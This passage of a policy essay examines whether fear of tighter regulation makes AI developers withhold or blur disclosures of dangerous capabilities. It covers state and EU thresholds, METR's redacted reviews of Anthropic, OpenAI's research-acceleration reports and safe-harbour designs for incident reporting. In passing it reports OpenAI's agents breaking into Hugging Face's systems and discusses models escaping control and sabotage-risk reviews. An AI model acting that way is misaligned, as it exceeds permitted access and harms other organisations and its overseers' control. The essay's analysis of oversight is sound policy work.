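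In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can therefore work out what the law requires and how much it could have to pay for not reporting, which it could not do from the federal statement of October.

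SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

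None of these laws began as a reaction to a developer's disclosure. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the next state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. California passed SB 53 and New York passed its act before Anthropic announced Mythos. Illinois legislators may have had Mythos in mind when they added audits, but their law otherwise followed the other two states' laws.

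The laws also limit what a state can do with the information it receives. Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because companies must disclose information, and the public and others then judge. The law does not let the state decide which models are good or bad. A developer that reports a danger in Illinois therefore faces no immediate ban under the same law, although legislators can still pass another law.

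The federal government may also end this arrangement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the government has opposed state rules for advanced AI. OpenAI, by contrast, has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard. A company that expects some regulation may prefer duties it already knows to whatever rules the federal government might adopt after the next alarming report.

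### The European threshold and the Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. Legislators added them as ChatGPT and similar products spread, so this change also followed abilities that the public could see.

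A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer will have difficulty proving this, since tests that find no danger cannot prove that a model is harmless.

The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria including the model's measured capabilities and number of users.

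| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | The commerce secretary |
| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Classified tests of hacking ability | The director of the National Security Agency |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The state legislature |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, subject to objections |

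A threshold based on computing power gives developers little reason to do badly on tests, since test results don't decide whether the rule applies. But as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, it can miss smaller models that gain worrying abilities through more efficient training. A regulator will want the power to correct this, and that power can bring back the ratchet effect.

Suppose a developer learns to build a dangerous model with only 10²⁴ operations. If it publishes the result, the Commission could designate that model or lower the threshold to cover all models of that size. Lowering the threshold would give the developer extra duties for its other small models too. In California the developer would have more time, because the legislature would have to pass an amendment. The developer with the most efficient training method has the most to lose from an easily changed threshold, much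 like the efficient firm in Laffont and Tirole's model. The Commission can also raise the threshold, which would help developers whose large models turned out to be harmless.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the best-known change to the European timetable, a delay to the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal they would apply as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready and companies had complained about the cost of complying, not because of any disclosures.

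The proposed delay is closer to the relenting that Kydland and Prescott described. The government had set a deadline, many companies weren't ready as it approached, and enforcing it would have been disruptive. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave car makers an extra year in 1973 for similar reasons. Companies that expect such delays have less reason to prepare for the next deadline. But the proposal kept the main duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, so it did little to change what their developers would lose by reporting a danger.

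### Tightening, relenting and other causes

Two American moves to tighten rules followed a developer's own disclosure: the plans for compulsory testing in May 2026 and the reporting mandate in October. Only the May plans responded to a capability, and the administration dropped them before they took effect. The June export controls went furthest, but they followed another company's report and suspicions of Chinese access. So none of these federal changes put a lasting limit on a model because its own developer had revealed what it could do.

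A developer could still reasonably fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, Hassett was talking about approval before release. A different president, or the same one after a serious attack, might have signed the stricter order. The October mandate is also recent, and the task force might still use the reports it collects to justify limits on models.

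Frequent reversals also affect developers' incentives. Biden's reporting rule lasted less than 15 months, and the export controls lasted 18 days. A developer has less to lose from prompting a rule that may soon be reversed, but it also has less reason to trust a promise of lenient treatment, which could be withdrawn just as quickly.

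## What AI developers revealed and withheld, 2023–2026

If AI developers decide what to disclose based on fear of stricter rules, we would expect them to test less, report later and give vaguer results wherever a worrying result would bring new duties, while staying as open as before about everything else. Withholding alone is weak evidence of that fear, because developers also keep secrets for other reasons.

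When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety. European legislators were still working on their AI law, and the United States had no reporting duties for such models, so no rule yet depended on these figures.

| Explanation | What a developer would hold back | What it would still share |
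|---|---|---|
| Ratchet effect | Results that could bring stricter duties, even from officials who promise secrecy | Results that carry no duties |
| Trade secrecy | Methods and measurements that rivals could copy | The same facts, in confidence, with officials or evaluators |
| Security | Working attacks and details of unrepaired flaws | The existence of the danger, and the details after repair |
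| Securities law | Claims that could mislead investors | Serious risks, in its filings |
| Wish to look capable | Poor results | Impressive results, as early as possible |

Securities law became important in 2026. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share offerings that September, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

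### Dangers that developers announced

The ratchet effect does not easily explain Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company published its model's hacking ability, the fact most likely to alarm officials, and restricted access to help defenders, as the security explanation predicts. Like the manager in Holmström's model of career concerns, it also had a reason to look capable. But the announcement doesn't refute the theory, because even in the disclosure game a developer publishes when the sales are worth more than the rules will cost.

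Developers' behaviour after they saw the government's reaction is more informative. *Locked Down*, by the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht, recounts that officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos and told OpenAI to hold back its next models for a while. A developer that discovered a hacking ability in its model in August therefore had more reason to hide it than Anthropic had in April.

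On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its own safety framework. It published the finding on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026), along with the restrictions it had placed on the model. The month's delay is consistent with caution about regulators, but also with the time it takes to check a preliminary finding and write it up.

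In the same report, OpenAI disclosed how it used computing power after the restrictions began, which it could easily have left out. In the first week, the computing power it gave to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A regulator could conclude that restricting one model does little to slow a company and that regulation should limit total computing power instead. OpenAI wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how companies use computing power freed this way.

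Leicht suggests that developers may be open with officials who have few formal powers over them partly because their own products alarm them, and partly because they worry about what the administration would do if they did not cooperate. Leicht thinks officials imposed the June export controls on Anthropic because they felt left out, although other accounts trace the controls to Amazon's findings and suspicions of Chinese access. If Leicht is right, developers expect silence to bring harsher treatment than candour, which is the reverse of the ratchet effect. But this would explain only what developers tell officials in private.

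### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and interviewed staff. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

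Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI, also with much uncertainty.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report before publication. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa adds that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

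The pattern of redactions fits trade secrecy better than fear of regulators. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the doubling to a general audience the same day. A company trying to avoid stricter rules would have cared more about suppressing that conclusion than the measurements behind it.

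In October METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Misalignment worries regulators at least as much as faster research does, but a review of it gives competitors less to copy.

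This comparison is weak partly because the study of faster research drew on a mass of data and so had more to remove, while the misalignment review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Some secrets could also matter to both rivals and governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its research. A rival could use that analysis to decide where to spend money, and a government could use it to judge how soon it needed to act.

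### A speed-up just below two

Anthropic has set its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, judged in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

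In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

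METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

This case comes closest to the theory's prediction of vaguer results. The estimate was near an important threshold, and the public wording placed it on the safer side and left out the uncertainty. But the wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, and the threshold came from the company's own policy, so a regulator was only one of the audiences it might have had in mind, along with the investors, staff and critics who were also reading.

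Such a threshold also leaves a developer much room to choose its method. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. A developer could pick a respectable method to stay below two, and an outsider could not prove why it chose that method. An honest developer would face the same range of estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure, so published results may become vaguer even if nobody is hiding anything.

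Within three months, Anthropic changed its position. In early November it told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a second amendment on 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

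The franker statement appeared in the document that investors can sue over, as the securities-law explanation predicts. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company would gain little by disputing a number it knew its critics had.

### OpenAI's figures and its request for rules

OpenAI published more about its automated research than it had to. In the September report, it disclosed that its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and that its research staff got 3.1 working days of effort from agents for each day of human work. Fortune (2026) called the picture "unusually granular". *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), a sequel published in November, added results on how often the agents succeeded.

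Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the work on inference code, which runs finished models for users. OpenAI published both the failures, which could put off investors, and the successes, which could alarm regulators. This is consistent with a company addressing both audiences, but also with one simply reporting what it found.

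OpenAI has asked the government to make publishing such figures mandatory rather than voluntary. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" that could evolve with the technology. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. OpenAI had already written that the law should make it and other companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors largely by themselves.

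OpenAI asked for duties that would depend on capabilities and change over time. This request seems to contradict the ratchet effect, because a developer that feared tighter rules after every alarming result should prefer a fixed threshold, especially one that does not depend on test results.

OpenAI may have expected these duties to cost it little, since it had just introduced continuous monitoring of Astra and a compulsory alignment test before wider use inside the company. It wanted the law to require monitoring and alignment tests of other leading developers too. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarks that a company that asks for regulation is usually asking for a particular kind. In Puller's model, a company gains from a stricter standard if its rivals find it expensive enough to meet. But OpenAI's frontier rivals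 have plenty of money, and Lehane wanted to exempt small developers, who would have found the duties hardest to afford.

A company also risks little by requesting a law that may never pass. OpenAI's endorsement of four Californian bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse, is better evidence of its intentions. But the legislature had already passed all four, and Stanciuc reports that the governor had signed two of them the day before. A company's conduct towards a bill would reveal more if its support could determine whether the bill became law. OpenAI's change of mind could also be sincere, since its own agents had broken into another company's systems that summer.

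### Promises to pause

Developers also have a commitment problem. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

An example with invented figures shows why such a promise is time-inconsistent. A developer promises to stop for six months if its models become too dangerous for its safeguards, and this wins it $200 million of business from cautious customers. When its models do become too dangerous, stopping alone would cost it $1 billion because customers would move to rivals, while breaking the promise would cost $400 million in lost trust, so it breaks the promise. If its rivals had to stop as well, it would keep the promise, because stopping would cost it only $300 million.

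Anthropic's prospectus follows this logic, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates both the dangers and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

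OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It did stop one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but other research continued. Pausing for two weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing for six months, so this shows little about what OpenAI would do if a pause threatened its place in the market.

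The developer that makes such a promise also writes the test for when it applies. In August, Anthropic listed an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to its policy. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as measurement improves, but if it can do so alone, it has the same freedom that makes a regulator's promises hard to believe.

A strict promise can discourage candour, just as a strict regulator can. Under the 2023 policy, a developer that found it had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards would have had to stop, so its managers had a reason to doubt any result that pointed that way. Once Anthropic had dropped the promise, it could admit to crossing a threshold with fewer consequences, and it did so nine months later. That sequence fits the theory, but the prospectus and METR's report could each have prompted the same admission. If developers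 admit more only because less follows from it, the public is better informed but no safer.

### Whether reports became fuller or thinner

No single measure tracks how much developers disclose about dangerous abilities. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere produce the closest multi-year measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average developer scored 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. The researchers changed the questions and the set of companies for the last edition, which partly explains the fall. Many of the questions are about training data and computing power rather than danger.

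President Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty between the last two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. If that duty had been making developers secretive, they should have become more open afterwards, but their scores fell. However, European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so developers did not simply move from strict rules to lenient ones. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, two months after the revocation, and took about three weeks to publish its first safety documentation. Competition explains this haste better than the ratchet effect does.

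METR's reviews look more closely at the results that developers would most want to hide. For OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed minor redactions on a discussion forum and said they did not affect the conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft report with and without redactions. METR (2026) again saw the full text of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the public version generally represented the evidence clearly.

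In May 2026, before anyone had redacted anything, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on evidence that was not public. The theory would predict a weak survey from a developer that did not want a clear answer, but a busy company could also produce one when it first tries to measure something difficult.

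| METR's review | Subject | What the developer kept from the public |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Minor details |
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Anthropic's models | Passages that METR could read |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Passages that METR could read |
| May 2026 | Automated research at Anthropic | Much of the underlying evidence, without specific redactions |
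| October 2026 | Misalignment at Anthropic | Nothing in METR's review |
| November 2026 | Automated research at Anthropic | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Whether developers withheld information in these reviews depended more on its subject than on the date. A developer that shows an evaluator more has more to redact afterwards, so a longer list of redactions does not mean that it has become more secretive. METR, for example, had far more access in November than in May.

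The government's 9 October demand for incident reports is a poor dividing line for comparing what developers disclosed before and after, because it did not clearly cover test results and less than two months of evidence followed it. OpenAI's November report was fuller than its September one in some respects, with researchers' views and an index of its models' overall abilities, but it dropped the section on how safety restrictions had affected the company's use of computing power. Two reports from one company are too few to show a trend in either direction.

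### A comparison that could isolate the motive

To find a ratchet effect, a researcher would need to compare test results that trigger legal duties with results that are equally valuable to rivals but trigger none. Suppose a new law attaches duties to tests of hacking but not to tests of automated research. A developer published 80 percent of both kinds of results before the law, but afterwards publishes 50 percent of the hacking results and 70 percent of the others. Competition or a share offering might explain a fall of 10 percentage points in both. The additional 20-point fall in hacking results would be evidence of a ratchet effect, provided that nothing else had changed for hacking alone, such as the risk of helping attackers.

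The researcher would also need to know which tests the developer had run and how much effort it had put into them. A developer that stopped testing for hacking would have no hacking results to withhold, so the share of its results that it published could rise. Evaluators working inside a company could record this information, but they would have to start before the law took effect.

Another test is whether developers will show the government in confidence what they withhold from the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version of METR's assessment, by subpoena if necessary. If Anthropic is worried only about competitors, it would risk little more than a leak by giving the government the evidence under strict secrecy. Secrecy would not reassure it if it is worried about new rules. Anthropic has already shown the evidence to METR, which has no power to impose duties on it.

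## Proposals to protect developers who disclose

American pilots report their mistakes to an organisation that cannot punish them. The arrangement grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

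The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking for reports of near misses in 1975 and promised leniency in return. Pilots were wary because the FAA also enforces the rules. In 1976 it handed the collection of reports to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before passing anything on. This arrangement, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is the best-known example of a safe harbour, a promise that, within stated limits, officials will not use information reported in good faith against the person who reports it.

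The FAA may not use reports sent to NASA in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

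Pilots can believe the promise because NASA holds the names and has no power to penalize them. Under the system, the FAA loses some chances to punish careless pilots, and its investigators cannot go back to the reporter with questions. The system could fail quickly if names leaked.

NASA has received about two million reports, but that total doesn't show how many pilots would have kept quiet without protection. Denmark allows a before-and-after comparison, because a 2001 law made reporting by air traffic controllers confidential, free of penalties and compulsory. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic control company, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only to 40 or 50, so most of the new reports concerned less serious events. Because the law introduced the protection and the duty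 to report at the same time, the figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

### Reduced fines for polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies a similar bargain under an audit policy adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000. An environmental fine usually has one part that takes back what the company saved by breaking the rules and another part that punishes the company. The EPA waives the whole punitive part if a company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. If the company finds the violation another way but meets the other conditions, the EPA waives 75 percent of the punitive part.

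Suppose a company saved $200,000 by neglecting a filter and would normally owe that amount plus a $500,000 penalty. If its own audit finds the problem, the company pays only the $200,000. If an employee notices the problem by chance, the company pays $325,000. It gives up its savings in both cases, so it never profits from breaking the rule and confessing later. The EPA doesn't offer these reductions for repeated violations, violations that caused serious harm, or violations that the law already required the company to look for.

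The policy makes auditing safer for companies, and its published conditions let them predict the penalty for disclosing a violation. But it is guidance that the EPA can change, and companies have mostly used it to report minor violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that self-reported violations were more likely than those the EPA had found to involve paperwork rather than emissions.

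Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution. Leniency therefore seems to work best where companies already expect officials to look. In 2011 they found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had reported violations, which is close to the opposite of the ratchet effect, and that these facilities went on to comply better. However, companies that choose to report may differ from others in ways the data did not capture.

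Pilots and polluters report that they broke an existing rule, but an AI developer that discovers a hacking ability in its model may not have broken any. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad American law requires developers to disclose alarming capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A developer that has done nothing illegal gains little from a waiver of fines and has more to fear from the rules officials may write next.

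### Penalties and future rules

American law already distinguishes between punishing a company and writing new rules. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company share technical details of computer attacks with the government. Officials may not use those details in enforcement against the company's lawful activities, but they may use them to develop new cybersecurity regulations. The FAA likewise wants pilots' reports so that it can improve its procedures.

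An individual pilot loses little when a report leads to a new procedure, because the procedure applies to every pilot. But a developer may be the only company with a particular ability, so a new rule may at first apply to it alone.

In an invented example, a developer's model breaks into another company's systems. If the developer reports the break-in, it will pay a $5 million fine. It also expects a 30 percent chance of having to add safeguards costing $20 million, which adds $6 million on average and brings the expected cost of reporting to $11 million. If it stays silent, there is a 40 percent chance that someone will find out. It would then pay $10 million for concealment and face the same expected $6 million in safeguards. The expected cost of silence is therefore $6.4 million, so the developer does not report.

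A safe harbour that waives the fine for developers who report lowers the cost of reporting to $6 million, and the developer reports. But if officials are more alarmed and the chance of new safeguards is 50 percent, reporting costs $10 million even with the safe harbour. Silence costs $8 million, so the developer again says nothing.

Let R be the expected cost of new rules, F the penalty for concealment and d the chance of discovery. With the fine waived, the developer reports if R is less than d(F + R), which means

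R < dF/(1 − d)

With these figures, the limit is about $6.7 million. Officials can raise it by punishing concealment more heavily or by making discovery more likely. They can also promise to keep R low, but few safe harbours include such a promise.

### Confidential reports, bonds and anonymity

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) set out an early plan for reporting by AI developers. They list four reasons a developer might hesitate to report: it could lose trade secrets, damage its reputation, face lawsuits, or take on risks that its competitors avoid. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

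The plan deals with each concern separately. Only the government would see how a developer trained its model. Other developers and independent experts would see information about risks and safeguards, sometimes without the developer's name. A company would receive this information only if it also contributed. If reporting became a legal duty, the law would protect participants from liability arising from their reports and punish false or careless reporting.

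Kolt and colleagues do not include stricter rules among the four concerns. They want reports to guide policy. If a developer reported a new biological capability, for example, government experts could propose more tests or other measures. The plan would therefore do little for a developer that fears stricter rules, though it would help one that fears its rivals or the courts.

They also suggest that developers pay a bond in advance and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. This makes the developer's own promise more credible but ties up its money. The incentive weakens as the developer recovers the bond. If a developer deposits $12 million and gets back $1 million a month, hiding a result puts $12 million at risk at the start but only $1 million in the last month. Whoever holds the bond must also be able to tell when a developer has hidden something.

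*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a narrower disclosure. A developer would tell the public when it first reached a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, but would not have to explain how it did so. A government institute could make the announcement and keep the developer anonymous. Developers would also publish their reasons for believing that their models were safe, but would not need a regulator to approve those reasons.

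If a developer reports anonymously and officials respond with a rule for every leading developer, it bears no more of the burden than its rivals. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so outsiders may guess which one reported. The developer also defines what counts as a major capability in its own safety plan, which it can rewrite.

### What governments have offered since

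New York keeps developers' incident reports confidential but makes no promise about future rules. Its RAISE Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and exempts the reports from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The exemption protects developers from bad publicity and from rivals who might learn from the details. State officials can still read the reports and ask for stricter laws, and the public cannot easily check whether officials acted on them.

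The definitions also limit what officials learn. One kind of critical incident is a developer losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. In aviation, reports of near misses are often the most useful. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California's officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's reporting threshold. A safe harbour only for reports of serious harm would not have covered that incident, which was one of the most instructive of the year.

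In October the federal government's Super Intelligence Force told developers that it would not tolerate late reports. In November, within five weeks, it urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relayed a newsletter from the research organisation CSIS.

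Accounts differ on whom the offer covers. The newsletter describes it as help for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reports a discussion of how banks, energy firms and emergency services could come forward without fear of legal consequences. But LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes encouragement not to punish AI companies whose models carry out attacks. Protecting a bank that admits its defences were weak would not help a developer that admits it lost control of its model.

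Even a developer that the offer clearly covered would have reason to be cautious. The group only made a recommendation, so agencies can ignore it, and it does not bind states or people who sue. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department said on 3 December that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI but would investigate and prosecute misconduct involving it. A year of flexibility may also end before officials finish drawing lessons from what a developer told them.

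### Evidence that does not depend on candour

Governments would need to make fewer promises if they had other sources of information. As Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), companies currently largely decide how, when and what to report after their models escape control.

Mandatory testing by an independent party prevents a developer from skipping tests or choosing weak ones. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the Trump administration for mandatory federal standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). This approach does not require a promise of leniency. It does require money, staff and time, and each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. It can also fail if the testers depend on the developer for payment or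 future access, or if the developer can delay when a model counts as finished.

GovAI, a research organisation, argues for independent investigations after incidents. OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but European rules do not require an outside investigation, so the developer can remain the main source of information about its own failure. An investigator with access to the records could find out whether the developer had seen earlier warnings.

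Developers are not in a position to report every incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for reporting that is independent of developers, partly because people can download AI models and run them on their own computers. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. Victims and researchers could report such an attack to officials even if nobody at an AI company knew of it. But outsiders usually learn about a dangerous ability only after someone has released or used the model.

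Employees learn of dangers before regulators do. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that California's SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer who came across an alarming result by accident might not be protected. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company had broken no law. As an example, Winter and Bullock say that releasing a model like Claude Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal, but could have done great harm.

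Whistleblower protection makes discovery more likely. In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 40 to 60 percent would raise the limit on R from $6.7 million to $15 million, so the developer would report even if it faced a 50 percent chance of new safeguards. The protection places little burden on companies beyond some unfounded complaints and a risk to trade secrets. But a company can respond by telling fewer employees about its results or by skipping tests, and an employee who reports a skipped test can't reveal what it would have found.

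Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A developer can avoid a hacking test, but it can hardly run its research without records of how much computing power its AI agents use, so this duty would be harder to escape by remaining ignorant. However, the duty would cover information that developers have strong commercial reasons to protect, and a company could still choose flattering definitions, for instance of what counts as work done by AI.

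### Checking compliance in California

California's law gives public bodies some power to verify what developers claim. The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Ziosi and others, is a guide to using that power, covering which companies the rules should apply to, how detailed their safety plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports. If developers expect officials to check a claim, they have less to gain by distorting it. Verification still needs skilled staff, and the report says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models.

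The report also says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in governing advanced AI, so developers can expect their evidence to shape later rules. A company has little reason to hide a model's new ability from an official who checks only whether the company followed its published plan. If the same official also recommends new rules, the company has to consider how its answers might affect them.

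Some of this pressure would ease if test results did not decide which companies the law covered. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying duties to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a threshold for individual models gives companies a reason to keep each model just below it, and that even measuring the computing power used in training is difficult. For example, it is unclear whether a company should count failed training runs, or the computing power an older model used to produce the training data.

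Suppose such a law covers every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that spends $5 billion is covered whether its latest model is harmless or dangerous, so a bad result cannot bring it under the law. Officials can easily check spending from company accounts, though companies near the threshold might move spending to a partner. The law would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. The threshold also doesn't settle how strict the duties are, so officials could still tighten them after an alarming report.

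### Rules announced in advance

Setting out in advance what will happen after a given result removes some of the developer's uncertainty. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs. For example, a law might require stronger protection against theft once a model can carry out a complex cyberattack without help.

Publishing the schedule makes it harder for officials to add demands later, because everyone can see when they depart from it. The White House's voluntary testing framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it gives developers no such assurance.

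Even a schedule that officials always follow can cause a ratchet effect, as the fixed formula in Weitzman's model did. A developer that knows a certain test result will cost it $50 million has a reason to avoid that result. An if-then rule helps only if its consequences are mild enough, or if someone other than the developer measures whether the condition has been met.

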